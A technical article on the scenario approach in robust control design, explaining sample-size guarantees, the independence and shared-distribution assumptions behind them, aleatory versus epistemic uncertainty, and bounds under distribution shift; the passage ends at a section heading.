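# When Sampled Scenarios Represent Deployment: The Assumptions Behind Scenario Guarantees

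## What a scenario guarantee says and where its assumptions enter

The scenario approach is a method for making a decision under uncertainty from a finite sample of situations. It developed in control engineering, where designers build controllers, which are rules or programs that turn measurements into commands such as a steering angle, a braking force or an insulin dose. A controller has to work in far more situations than anyone can check. The designer therefore collects N of them, finds the best controller that behaves acceptably in all N, and relies on a theorem that bounds the probability of failure in a new one. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) set out the idea for optimization in general, and *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied it to control. *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) lists applications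 that include brake actuators, blood-glucose regulators and power systems with intermittent sources.

A recent survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), places the scenario method next to "probably approximately correct" learning, Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework for learning from examples. Both guarantee that the result is nearly right unless the data were unusually misleading. The scenario theorem doesn't require knowing how likely each situation is, but it assumes that the N situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and it bounds the probability of failure under that same distribution. Controllers trained on simulated or recorded data often break one of these conditions, and how much this weakens the guarantee depends on which one.

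### The scenario program

A scenario, written δ, is one value of everything uncertain that the controller may face: an initial state, a sequence of wind gusts, the layout of a road. The decision x is here a list of d controller parameters. For each scenario the designer writes a safety constraint f(x, δ) ≤ 0, for instance that the vehicle keeps a metre away from every obstacle. Strict robust design would enforce the constraint for every possible δ, which usually means infinitely many constraints and an intractable problem. The scenario program draws δ₁, …, δ_N from a sampling distribution P and keeps only those N constraints:

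$$\min_x \; c(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x,\delta_i) \le 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,N,$$

where c(x) is a cost such as energy use or settling time. Its solution x* satisfies the constraint in every sampled scenario. How it fares elsewhere is the business of the violation probability,

$$V(x) = P\{\delta : f(x,\delta) > 0\},$$

the probability that a new scenario from P breaks the constraint under decision x.

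In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) give a small example in which a compensator with two adjustable gains has to suppress the effect of a measured disturbance on a system with four uncertain parameters. They drew 5,206 sets of parameters and minimized the largest output variance over all of them, which gave gains of −0.50 and −0.53 and a variance bound of 1.16. By the theorem, the variance exceeds 1.16 on at most 1 percent of possible systems.

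That conclusion carries a proviso, because x* depends on the draw. A sample can be unrepresentative; in the extreme case the same scenario turns up N times. No theorem can rule such draws out, but it can bound their probability. Hence the two numbers in the guarantee:

$$P^N\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon\} \le \beta.$$

The risk level ε limits the probability of failure in one new scenario. The confidence parameter β limits the probability of drawing a bad sample of N scenarios. Pᴺ denotes the joint distribution of N independent draws from P. In the compensator example, ε was 0.01 and β was 10⁻¹⁰.

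### How many scenarios suffice

The sharp result dates from 2008. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that with d decision variables

$$P^N\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon\} \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i},$$

so it is enough to choose N large enough that the sum is at most β. The sum has a familiar meaning: it is the probability that a coin with probability ε of heads comes up heads fewer than d times in N tosses. The program has to be convex in x, which means, among other things, that any mixture of two acceptable decisions is itself acceptable. The way the constraint depends on δ can be as irregular as one likes. The proof also assumes that the acceptable set has a nonempty interior and that the solution exists and is unique, though a tie-break rule can supply uniqueness. For a class of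 problems called fully supported, in which exactly d scenarios pin down the solution, the inequality is an equality, so nobody can improve the bound for convex programs in general.

A simpler condition that implies the exact one, given by Campi and colleagues in their tutorial, is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

For a controller with d = 10 parameters, a risk level ε = 0.05 and a confidence parameter β = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/β) is 13.82 and the bracket is 23.82. Multiplying by 40 gives 952.6, so N = 953 scenarios suffice. This example recurs throughout. The exact sum first drops below 10⁻⁶ at N = 643, so 643 scenarios are enough. With 953, the exact formula certifies a violation probability of about 0.034 instead of 0.05 at the same β, or a β of about 4 × 10⁻¹² at ε = 0.05.

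The number of scenarios required depends much less on the confidence parameter β than on the risk level ε. Tightening β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² adds about 550 scenarios to the simple formula, whereas halving ε doubles the total. The 2005 result of Calafiore and Campi was far more sensitive to β. It bounded only the average of V, and turning that average into a high-confidence statement required N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, which is 200 million scenarios in the running example. The bound in their 2006 paper had β inside a logarithm. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, it required 1,344 scenarios, while the formula of Campi and Garatti requires 581.

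### Complexity in place of the number of parameters

The convex theorem does not cover a neural-network controller, whose safety constraint is not convex in the weights and whose d may be in the millions. Later bounds replace d with the complexity, the smallest number of scenarios that are enough to reproduce the same decision. If 3 of the 953 scenarios are enough to recover x* and no 2 are, the complexity is 3. The complexity never exceeds d for convex programs, but it can for non-convex ones, and Campi and colleagues give an example with two variables and complexity 6. From the data, the designer can compute the complexity but not V. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, showed that for convex programs V lies close to a value set by the complexity, whatever P is.

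The upper bound now covers non-convex programs too. In the form restated by Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, a decision of complexity k < N has a violation probability of at most 1 − t, with confidence 1 − β, where t is the only solution between 0 and 1 of

$$N\binom{N}{k}\,t^{N} = \beta\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}\binom{j}{k}\,t^{j}.$$

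With N = 953 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives about 0.026 for complexity 3 and 0.040 for complexity 10. The highest complexity at which 0.05 can still be certified is 15. Dropping convexity therefore weakens the guarantee only modestly, provided that the design procedure meets three conditions. The order of the scenarios must not affect the decision; adding scenarios that the decision already satisfies must leave it unchanged; and adding one that it violates must change it. Exact constrained optimization meets all three. Ordinary neural-network training often does not, since adding a scenario that the network already satisfies can still shift the weights. Carè and colleagues keep the sampling assumption that scenarios are independent and identically distributed.

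### Where the proof uses each assumption

The 2005 proof that the average violation is small starts with N + 1 scenarios instead of N. We solve N + 1 programs, each leaving out a different scenario, and check whether each solution violates the scenario left out. If it does, putting that scenario back changes the solution. Such scenarios are called support constraints, and convex geometry allows at most d of them. So at most d of the N + 1 solutions violate the scenario they left out, whichever scenarios are drawn.

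The argument so far uses only counting, and probability enters when we ask how often a particular check fails. Because the draws are independent and identically distributed, any of the N + 1 scenarios could equally well have been the one left out, so every check has the same probability of failing, at most d/(N + 1). If the scenarios came from different distributions, the failures could concentrate on the last one drawn, which is the one that matters. The left-out scenario is also a fresh draw from P, independent of the N that shaped the decision, so its probability of failing the check equals the average of V. In the running example, that average is at most 10/954, or about 1 percent.

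The exact theorem leans harder on independence, because it has to find the whole distribution of V. Campi and Garatti begin with fully supported problems. In a sample of m scenarios exactly d determine the solution, and by symmetry each of the possible choices of d is equally likely to be the decisive one. Fix a choice and let α be the violation probability of the decision that those d scenarios produce. The choice is decisive if the other m − d scenarios all satisfy that decision. Each does so with probability 1 − α, and since the draws are independent the probabilities multiply to (1 − α)^(m−d). Some choice must be decisive, so the probabilities add up to one:

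$$\binom{m}{d}\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{m-d}\,F(d\alpha) = 1 \quad \text{for every } m \ge d,$$

where F is the distribution of α. Only F(α) = α^d satisfies all these equations at once. Putting it back, with m = N and the integral running from ε to 1, yields the binomial sum. The rest of the proof shows that convex problems with fewer decisive scenarios do no worse.

When scenarios are correlated, the probability of satisfying all of them is no longer the product of the individual probabilities. If consecutive scenarios resemble each other, a decision that satisfies one will probably satisfy the next, so the next adds little evidence. A controller that skids in rain can pass a thousand snapshots from one dry afternoon. The powers of 1 − α then overstate how much the sample has tested.

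The assumption that sampling and deployment share a distribution is easier to miss, because the proof uses the same symbol, α, in two places. It sets the probability that the sampled scenarios pass, and it is also the V in the final bound. The two coincide only because the same measure generates the scenarios and scores the result. Calafiore and Campi note that P "plays a double role". If the controller is deployed under a distribution P′, with violation probability V′(x), the sample constrains α, but the proof establishes nothing about V′(x).

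### What "distribution-free" promises

Researchers in this field call the guarantee distribution-free, which is accurate in the narrow sense that the designer need not know P, estimate it or assume a shape for it. Campi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in their 2021 article. They fitted a strip of minimum width, with three adjustable parameters, around 100 random points, repeated this 1,000 times and computed the true V each time. They then did the same with points drawn from a quite different distribution. The new points lay much closer to a straight line, so the strips looked very different, but V had the same distribution in both cases, with an average of 3/101.

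The designer does need P to exist, to stay fixed while the sample is collected, and to be the distribution of interest. "Distribution-free" means that the bound holds for every P, with V calculated under that same P, so a sample from one distribution does not certify a controller under another. If P gives icy roads probability zero, a controller can fail on every icy road and still have V = 0. Its failure rate in use is then at least the share of roads it meets that are icy. In the compensator example, the scenarios came from a uniform distribution over two underlying quantities, so the 1 percent holds under that distribution and applies to a factory's actual plants only if they are distributed the same way.

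### Losses in ε and losses in β

Two inequalities show where a broken assumption affects the guarantee. Both use the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Suppose first that the sample is sound but deployment follows P′. For a fixed decision x, "a new scenario breaks the constraint" is a single event, so its probability can change by no more than the distance:

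$$V'(x) \le V(x) + \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

With a distance of 0.02, the certified 0.05 becomes 0.07. The confidence remains 1 − β. The loss falls on ε.

Now let deployment follow P, but let the N scenarios have some joint law Q other than that of N independent draws, because they are correlated or because their distribution moved during collection. The relevant event is now "the sample is a bad one", and the same reasoning gives

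$$Q\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon\} \le \beta + \mathrm{TV}(Q, P^N).$$

Here ε stays at 0.05 and β increases. The relative increase can be very large because designers choose β to be tiny. A distance of 0.01 between the joint laws raises β from 10⁻⁶ to 0.010001, about ten thousand times the intended value.

Sometimes the same defect fits either inequality, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a slightly faulty generator draws 953 independent scenarios from a distribution at distance 0.001 from the intended one. If we treat the fault as a mismatch between sampling and deployment, the risk level rises from 0.05 to 0.051. If we treat it as a defect in the joint law, the distance accumulates over the draws and can reach 1 − 0.999⁹⁵³, about 0.61, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. When the draws are independent and identically distributed, one should therefore apply the theorem to the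 distribution that produced them and add its distance from the intended distribution to ε.

Both inequalities need a number for the distance, which cannot be determined from the sample alone. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), which applies scenario bounds to parked electric vehicles, states that provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without some connection between P and P′. The problem also arises outside scenario programs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies classifiers that may decline to answer, and its formal guarantees hold only for the distribution used in certification. In CLINC, a collection of user requests, out-of-scope requests made up 6.25 percent of the evaluation pool but 18.18 percent of the official test mixture. When out-of-scope requests made up 30 percent, the precision of an unrevised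 policy fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests.

In learned control the assumptions fail in at least seven ways:

- A simulator generates the scenarios, so P is the simulator's distribution and differs from that of the physical system.
- Nobody knows how often certain operating conditions occur, and the designer has to pick a distribution over them by judgment.
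- The controller alters the situations it meets, much as congestion forecasts go wrong once operators reroute traffic by them, an example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).
- Engineers cut many scenarios out of a few long trajectories, which leaves neighbouring scenarios correlated.
- The environment drifts after data collection, a limitation that *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) acknowledges for its own method of testing digital twins, simulators that mirror a particular real system.
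- A team revises the controller after seeing its results and certifies the new version on the same scenarios, which are no longer independent of the design.
- Testers deliberately oversample rare failures, which they can correct for if, as *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) requires, the ratio between the sampling and target distributions is known and bounded.

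## What the violation probability is a probability of

A certified violation probability of 0.05 is a probability under a distribution over scenarios, and the scenario theorem does not specify what that distribution describes. It may describe how situations vary from one use of the controller to the next (aleatory uncertainty) or how unsure an engineer is about something that never varies (epistemic uncertainty). A bound of 5 percent means quite different things in the two cases.

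### Variation between uses and ignorance of a fixed fact

Number the uses of a controller j = 1, 2, … and split each scenario into two parts, δ_j = (a_j, e). The aleatory part a_j takes a new value at every use, drawn independently from a distribution P_a. The epistemic part e has the same value in every use, and nobody knows it. For a given e, the controller has the failure rate

$$V_e(x) = P_a\{a : f(x,(a,e)) > 0\}.$$

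By the law of large numbers, the share of uses in which x fails tends to V_e(x) at the true value of e, whatever anyone believed about e beforehand.

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with a car. If the driver applies the same force repeatedly, the car reaches a slightly different speed each time, and this variation is aleatory. The uncertainty about the car's mass, known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, is epistemic. They see no logical justification for reasoning about the mass with probabilities unless somebody knows which masses are more likely.

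Engineers disagree about how to distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the observer. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) uses a more pragmatic test, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. If a payload is sealed and nobody may open or weigh it, its mass looks aleatory under the pragmatic test, even though it is the same on every trip. The definition above instead uses whether the quantity changes between uses, because that is what matters for interpreting V. Whether it changes depends on which uses we count. If a manufacturer supplies many fleets, each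 with a payload of its own, the mass is fixed within a fleet but varies between fleets.

Some doubt that the distinction is worth making. According to *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, the Bayesian school holds that a single probability distribution can model any uncertainty, whatever its origin. The US National Academies reviewed a set of guidelines for earthquake hazard analysis, found no clear rationale in them for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, and questioned how much decision makers need the separation. A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions the view that ambiguity about the classification doesn't matter unless it affects the decision. That view is reasonable, but how uncertainty is classified sometimes does affect the decision.

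### One payload for a whole fleet

A thousand delivery robots carry identical payloads whose mass nobody has measured. An engineer writes down a prior, a distribution expressing how plausible each mass seems, and designs a controller using 953 masses drawn from it. The controller fails for masses that together have 5 percent of the prior probability. The draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution, so the scenario theorem applies in full. But the payloads all have the same mass, so the controller fails on every robot or on none, and the 5 percent is the engineer's degree of belief that it fails on all of them.

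Now suppose each robot carries a different payload, with masses drawn independently from the same distribution. The program, samples, controller and bound are unchanged, but about 50 of the 1,000 robots now fail, usually between 36 and 64. The 5 percent is now a failure rate that one could check by counting failed robots.

The expected number of failures is 50 in both cases, so someone who cares only about that average can ignore the distinction, as the Bayesian school suggests. The distinction matters when a decision depends on whether robots fail together. If a second robot stands by to take over from the first, both fail with probability 0.0025 when their masses are independent and 0.05 when they share one. The distinction also affects testing. If the robots share a mass, one trial run shows whether the whole fleet will fail. If their masses are independent, 20 successful robots are only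 weak evidence of a failure rate below 5 percent, since all 20 would succeed 36 percent of the time at that rate.

Reliability engineers face the same difficulty. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* advises that it may be important for the input distributions to capture only aleatory uncertainty if reliability is to mean the long-run proportion of systems that meet a requirement. In *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, Beck, Bosse and Rodrigues (2022) discuss annual collapse rates of buildings and describe modelling uncertainties as non-ergodic, meaning that averaging over possible values is not the same as averaging over time, since an overlooked weakness in a building, for example, is present every year.

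### The draw of the data and the dataset in hand

The parameter ε concerns the next scenario, and β concerns the draw of the data. Neither expresses the engineer's uncertainty about e unless the engineer has put that uncertainty into P. Once the data are drawn, V(x\*) is a fixed number that either exceeds ε or does not, and β describes how often it would exceed ε if the whole procedure were repeated on new datasets.

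In their talk *Data-Driven Optimization via the Scenario Approach*, Garatti and Campi described this as a seller's perspective. If a million customers each bring their own dataset and β is 10⁻⁶, the seller can expect at most one to receive a false bound. A buyer has one dataset, has seen its complexity, and wants to know how far to trust its bound.

The buyer's question cannot be answered from the data alone. *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) proves this with a problem in two variables, where the decision is the lowest point in the plane that lies above every sampled curve. Each curve is V-shaped with probability 1 − q, with its tip on a high horizontal segment, and is otherwise U-shaped and lower down. A typical sample contains several V-shaped curves, and the lowest acceptable point is where two of them cross, so the complexity is 2. The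 complexity is 1 only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped curve. The decision then violates practically every V-shaped curve outside the sample, so the violation probability V is at least 1 − q. With q = 0.1, a buyer who observes complexity 1 has a decision that fails at least 90 percent of the time, and making q smaller brings this as close to 100 percent as one likes.

This is consistent with the earlier complexity bounds. With 20 scenarios and q = 0.1, complexity 1 occurs with probability 1.81 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the seller will practically never meet such a customer. The theorem limits the probability that low complexity and high violation occur together, so violation could still be high in most of the rare datasets with low complexity.

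A prior can exclude that possibility, and it need not be a prior over all the distributions that might have generated the data, which would be very hard to specify. It only has to cover how often each complexity occurs. Let p_k be the probability that a dataset of size N yields complexity k. As in the proof of the exact theorem, the N − k scenarios outside the decisive set must all satisfy the decision, and adding up over the possible sets gives

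$$P^N\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon \text{ and complexity } k\} \le g_k(\varepsilon) = \min\left\{\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k},\,1\right\}.$$

The joint event is also no likelier than p_k. Averaging over the prior and dividing by the average probability of seeing complexity k yields

$$\Pr\{V(x^*) > \varepsilon \mid \text{complexity } k\} \le \frac{E[\min(p_k,\, g_k(\varepsilon))]}{E[p_k]}.$$

The result requires a convex program in which the decisive scenarios alone reproduce the decision.

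In the running example, with 953 scenarios and 10 parameters, suppose the buyer observes complexity 3. The seller's bound on V is 0.026 with β = 10⁻⁶. If the buyer regards every distribution over the complexities 0 to 10 as equally credible, then E[p₃] = 1/11, and the formula gives about 98 percent confidence that V is below 0.026. To reduce the probability that V exceeds the bound to one in a million for this dataset, the buyer has to raise the bound to 0.036. The prior hardly matters at ε = 0.05, where g₃ is about 10⁻¹³. Even if the buyer had expected complexity 3 in only one dataset in a million, the probability that V exceeds 0.05 would be at most one in ten million.

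The prior matters more when ε is close to the limit of what the data support. Garatti and Campi took N = 2,500, an observed complexity of 10 and ε = 0.01. With 10 variables and a uniform prior, the buyer's confidence is at least 99.77 percent. With 1,000 variables, a uniform prior spreads belief over 1,001 possible complexities, so a complexity of 10 is itself unlikely, and the guaranteed confidence drops to 6 percent. Raising ε to 0.015 increases it to 99.86 percent. They also tested the theory on a public collection of 68,040 image records by fitting the smallest box around 500 records with 25 attributes each. The complexity was 13, which implied with high confidence that fewer than 7 percent of new images would fall outside the box. Over 10,000 repetitions, each with a new selection of 500 records, the runs with complexity 13 agreed with the prediction.

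The buyer's confidence is a degree of belief about V, which is still the failure rate under whichever distribution generated the data. Garatti and Campi deliberately kept the two separate. If they had averaged V over the possible distributions, they could not have concluded that the long-run failure rate is low in the problem at hand.

### Three treatments of mixed uncertainty

Most controllers face both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the robots share a payload of 2, 3 or 4 kg and meet a new gust of wind on every trip.

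| Shared payload | Engineer's belief | Failure rate per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 3 kg | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 4 kg | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The simplest treatment draws a mass and a gust together for each scenario. The violation probability is then the average of the failure rates, weighted by belief in each mass: 0.005 + 0.012 + 0.030 = 0.047. The controller meets a limit of 0.05, although no possible fleet has a failure rate of 4.7 percent. The second treatment requires the limit to hold for every mass, and the controller fails because its worst failure rate is 0.30. The third, nested sampling, draws a mass in an outer loop, then draws many gusts for that mass in an inner loop and counts the failures. This gives a distribution of failure rates. Here the engineer is 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 3 percent and believes there is a 10 percent chance that it is 30 percent.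 Whether that is acceptable depends on how sure the engineer has to be that the rate is within the limit.

In the NASA Langley paper *Robust Design in the Presence of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Crespo (2026) warns against sampling both kinds of uncertainty in a single loop, because the predicted failure probability may be considerably smaller than the actual one. Li and colleagues complain that engineers still mix the two, sometimes without noticing. A pooled bound still gives some information about the actual fleet. If the average failure rate is at most ε, then by Markov's inequality the engineer's probability that the true rate exceeds c is at most ε/c. A pooled bound of 0.05 thus leaves up to a one-in-six chance of a rate above 30 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the true rate is at most 0.05, we would need a pooled bound of 0.0025, for which the simple formula requires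 19,053 scenarios instead of 953. Any error in the prior carries over to both statements.

Requiring the bound for every epistemic value avoids the prior. In a scenario program, the designer can enforce the constraint for each sampled gust at every mass in a set E of possible masses:

$$\max_{e \in E} f(x,(a_i,e)) \le 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,N.$$

If f is convex in x, so is this maximum, and the original theorem applies to the gusts alone. In the running example, 953 gusts are still enough. However, the resulting controller is more cautious, and none exists if no decision satisfies every constraint. The true mass must also lie in E, and computing the maximum can be very hard. The theorem then bounds the probability of a gust that causes failure for at least one mass in E, which may exceed the largest individual failure rate. If no gust causes more than one of the 2 kg, 3 kg and 4 kg robots to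 fail, this probability is 0.34 in the example, compared with 0.30 for the worst mass.

Crespo extends the idea to designs based on only a finite number of epistemic values. The bound depends on a modified complexity, which counts each aleatory scenario that either affects the design or leads to failure for some value in E. In an illustrative problem with β = 10⁻⁴, the bound was 0.303 for a design from 50 aleatory scenarios and 0.0044 for one from 5,000. Adding epistemic values does not necessarily lower the bound. Counting the scenarios requires searching all of E for each one. A search that stops at a local optimum can miss a failure, which would make the bound too low.

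The same problem shows the effect of ignoring epistemic uncertainty. The designer must draw the smallest circle around randomly scattered points, but a fixed, unknown error will shift and resize the circle. A design that ignored this error had an area of 128.8, and its failure probability ranged from 0.0001 to 0.024 depending on the error. A design that allowed for the error had an area of 245.7, but its failure probability stayed at or below about 0.001.

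Crespo estimated these ranges by nested sampling, with 200 epistemic values and 10,000 aleatory ones, or two million evaluations per design. The 200 epistemic values are weak evidence for a claim about the worst case, because a sample of that size has a 13 percent chance of missing a region that contains 1 percent of the epistemic values. If none of the 200 gives a failure probability above the limit, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fraction of E that does still extends to 1.8 percent. With 1,000 values and none above the limit, it extends to 0.37 percent. Readers can also mistake the spread of a nested result for sampling error, as *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) demonstrates with simple examples. Sampling more gusts in the inner loop makes each failure rate more precise, but narrowing the spread between a fleet with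 2 kg payloads and one with 4 kg payloads requires weighing the payload.

For controllers that act over many steps, Badings, Romao and colleagues combine random disturbances with a guarantee for every parameter value in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022). Their example is a drone with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg flying in random wind. They divide the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions. For each sampled disturbance, they compute a box containing every next state the drone could reach with any mass in that range. A scenario theorem converts the number of boxes wholly inside a region into a lower bound on the probability of moving there, and the number that touch the region into an upper bound. The controller then maximizes the probability of reaching the goal safely under the least favourable probabilities within these bounds.

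Badings and colleagues tested a drone that had to reach a target within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. A controller designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg fell below its guaranteed success probability from 6 percent of starting states when the actual mass was at the edge of the range. The controller that allowed for every mass in the range met its guarantee from all starting states. They had set the random disturbance almost to zero, so the shortfall is due to the unknown mass, and drawing more disturbance samples for the 1 kg model would not have removed it.

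## Guarantees that survive a bounded mismatch between sampling and deployment

Designers often know that deployment will differ somewhat from the sampled scenarios without knowing how. They may still be able to say that the deployment distribution P′ lies within some distance of the sampling distribution P. The requirement on the controller then becomes an ambiguous chance constraint, which limits the violation probability for every distribution in an ambiguity set 𝒜:

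$$\sup_{P' \in \mathcal{A}} P'\{\delta : f(x,\delta) > 0\} \le \varepsilon.$$

If 𝒜 contains only P, this is an ordinary chance constraint. Here 𝒜 contains every distribution within a stated distance of P, whereas the sets in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) are centred on the observed data. How hard the requirement is to meet depends heavily on how we measure distance.

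### Total variation and density ratios

If the total variation distance between P and P′ is at most t, then V′ ≤ V + t, as shown earlier. This bound can't be improved without further information, because P′ could move probability t from scenarios the controller handles to one it doesn't. To keep V′ below ε, the design has to keep V below ε − t. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) call this stricter target the perturbed risk level in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*. In the running example, where ε = 0.05, t = 0.02 lowers the target to 0.03, and the simple formula then requires 1,588 scenarios instead of 953. It requires 4,764 when t = 0.04, and no number of scenarios is enough when t = 0.05.

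The other simple transfer assumes that no scenario is more than c times as likely under P′ as under P. Integrating the density ratio over the failing scenarios gives

$$V'(x) = \int_{f(x,\delta)>0} \frac{dP'}{dP}(\delta)\,P(d\delta) \le c\,V(x).$$

With ε = 0.05 and c = 3, the bound becomes 0.15. To restore 0.05, the design must achieve 0.05/3 under P, which takes 2,858 scenarios by the simple formula. The designer can instead keep the original 953 scenarios and accept less confidence. Heinlein and colleagues show that evaluating the original confidence bound at ε/c is enough. The exact binomial sum then gives a β of about 0.045 instead of the intended 10⁻⁶.

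Which transfer gives the smaller bound depends on the risk level. Suppose that icy roads make up 1 percent of the sampled scenarios and 3 percent of those in deployment, and that nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 0.02 and the largest density ratio is 3. A certified risk of 0.05 becomes 0.07 if we add the distance and 0.15 if we multiply by the ratio. A certified risk of 0.005 becomes 0.025 and 0.015, respectively. Both methods give 0.03 when the certified risk is 0.01, since the failures could then be exactly the icy-road scenarios.

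Heinlein and colleagues found the same advantage for density ratios at low risk. They drew 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each of five distance measures, they looked for the central normal distribution around which the smallest ambiguity set would cover all 25. The largest density ratio was 2.05, so keeping the risk below 0.01 across the set required a risk below 0.0049 under the central distribution. The total variation distance was 0.24, which left no usable target. The Hellinger and Kullback–Leibler distances also gave a target of zero, and the chi-square distance gave 0.0003. In this example, the density ratio was the best choice for every risk level below 0.4.

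A bounded ratio is a strong assumption, however. It fails if deployment contains anything that P makes impossible, and it can fail for distributions that look almost identical. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.05 apart have a total variation distance of only 0.02, but their density ratio has no upper limit, because it keeps growing in the tail. For one-dimensional normal distributions whose means are m apart, with standard deviation σ̂ for sampling and σ < σ̂ for deployment, Heinlein and colleagues obtain

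$$c = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma}\exp\left(\frac{m^2}{2(\hat\sigma^2-\sigma^2)}\right).$$

If the sampling distribution P has a standard deviation of 2, and the deployment distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean one unit away, then c = 2.36. So a designer who can choose P should make it wider than any distribution expected in deployment. The best central distribution in the experiment had a standard deviation of 2.03, slightly larger than that of the widest distribution it might have had to cover.

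### Why a small Wasserstein distance is not enough

Neither transfer takes account of how similar two scenarios are. Suppose that obstacles stand at a few fixed points and a simulator places each of them one millimetre too far left. No simulated position then matches a real one, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and both transfers are useless. The Wasserstein distance is a more natural measure of this error. It is

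$$W(P,P') = \inf_Q E_Q[d(\delta,\delta')],$$

where d is a distance between scenarios and Q ranges over the couplings of P and P′. A coupling is a joint distribution of pairs (δ, δ′) in which δ has distribution P and δ′ has distribution P′. One can think of it as a plan for turning sampled scenarios into deployment scenarios, and W is the average displacement under the cheapest plan. In the obstacle example it is at most one millimetre. W has the units of d, so if a scenario combines masses, speeds and positions, the designer has to decide how many kilograms count as much as a metre.

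A small W does not by itself bound V′. Suppose a designer sets a robot's rated load x* to the largest sampled payload, and payloads under P are spread evenly between 2.999 and 3.000 kg. With 953 scenarios, x* is typically about a milligram below 3 kg, and V is about 0.001. If every payload in use weighs one gram more, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 kg, but every payload exceeds x*, so V′ is 1. We can shrink the spread and the shift together, so V′ can equal 1 at any positive distance.

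The example is extreme, but the weakness is common in scenario programs. The optimizer improves the objective until a constraint stops it, so the solution often lies on the boundary of at least one constraint. Any probability mass just inside that boundary can cross it at almost no transport cost.

The damage depends on how much probability lies just below x*. If the payloads are instead spread evenly between 2 and 4 kg, adding a gram to each overloads only another 0.05 percent of the robots. A worse P′ at the same distance changes only the payloads just below x*, making each slightly too heavy. An average displacement of one gram can then overload another 3.2 percent.

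### A margin around each scenario

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, solve the problem by checking each scenario together with everything within a margin R of it. They developed the method for attackers who slightly alter the inputs of a finished model, and then noticed that it also handles a change of distribution. Let

$$V_R(x) = P\{\delta : f(x,\tilde\delta) > 0 \text{ for some } \tilde\delta \text{ with } d(\delta,\tilde\delta) \le R\}.$$

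This is the probability that a scenario from P lies within R of a failure. It is at least V, and it can be estimated from the sampled scenarios because it refers only to P.

Now assume W(P, P′) ≤ μ, where μ is the mismatch. The definition of W as an infimum means that for any η > 0, however small, some coupling Q has an average displacement of at most μ + η. By Markov's inequality, few pairs can be much further apart than the average:

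$$Q\{d(\delta,\delta') > R\} \le \frac{\mu+\eta}{R}.$$

Take a deployment scenario δ′ that breaks the constraint and look at its partner δ. If the two are within R of each other, then δ lies within R of a failure, an event with probability V_R(x). If not, the pair is among the few that are far apart. Adding the two probabilities and letting η shrink to zero gives

$$V'(x) \le V_R(x) + \frac{\mu}{R}.$$

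It remains to bound V_R(x*) from the data. For this Campi and colleagues use the adversarial complexity, s_R. In an ordinary scenario program it is the number of sampled scenarios that lie within R of a failure under x*, plus any others that touch their constraint. If the program allows some scenarios to break the constraint at a penalty, those count too. For a count k < N, let z be the smaller of the two nonnegative solutions of

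$$\binom{N}{k}z^{N-k} = \frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}z^{i-k} + \frac{\beta}{6N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{4N}\binom{i}{k}z^{i-k},$$

and write ε̄(k) = 1 − z. As N grows, ε̄(k) approaches k/N, the observed share of scenarios that count. The final result is

$$P^N\left\{V'(x^*) \le \bar\varepsilon(s_R) + \frac{\mu}{R}\right\} \ge 1-\beta.$$

The usual conditions for convex scenario programs still apply, and for any fixed decision the probability that a scenario falls exactly on the boundary must be zero. Campi and colleagues expect similar results for non-convex problems but do not prove them. For a neural-network controller, we can still use the inequality V′ ≤ V_R + μ/R, because it holds for any decision. We can then bound V_R by testing the finished controller on fresh scenarios from P. If we test 270 scenarios and all lie more than R from a failure, V_R is at most 0.05 with confidence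 1 − 10⁻⁶.

### Choosing the margin

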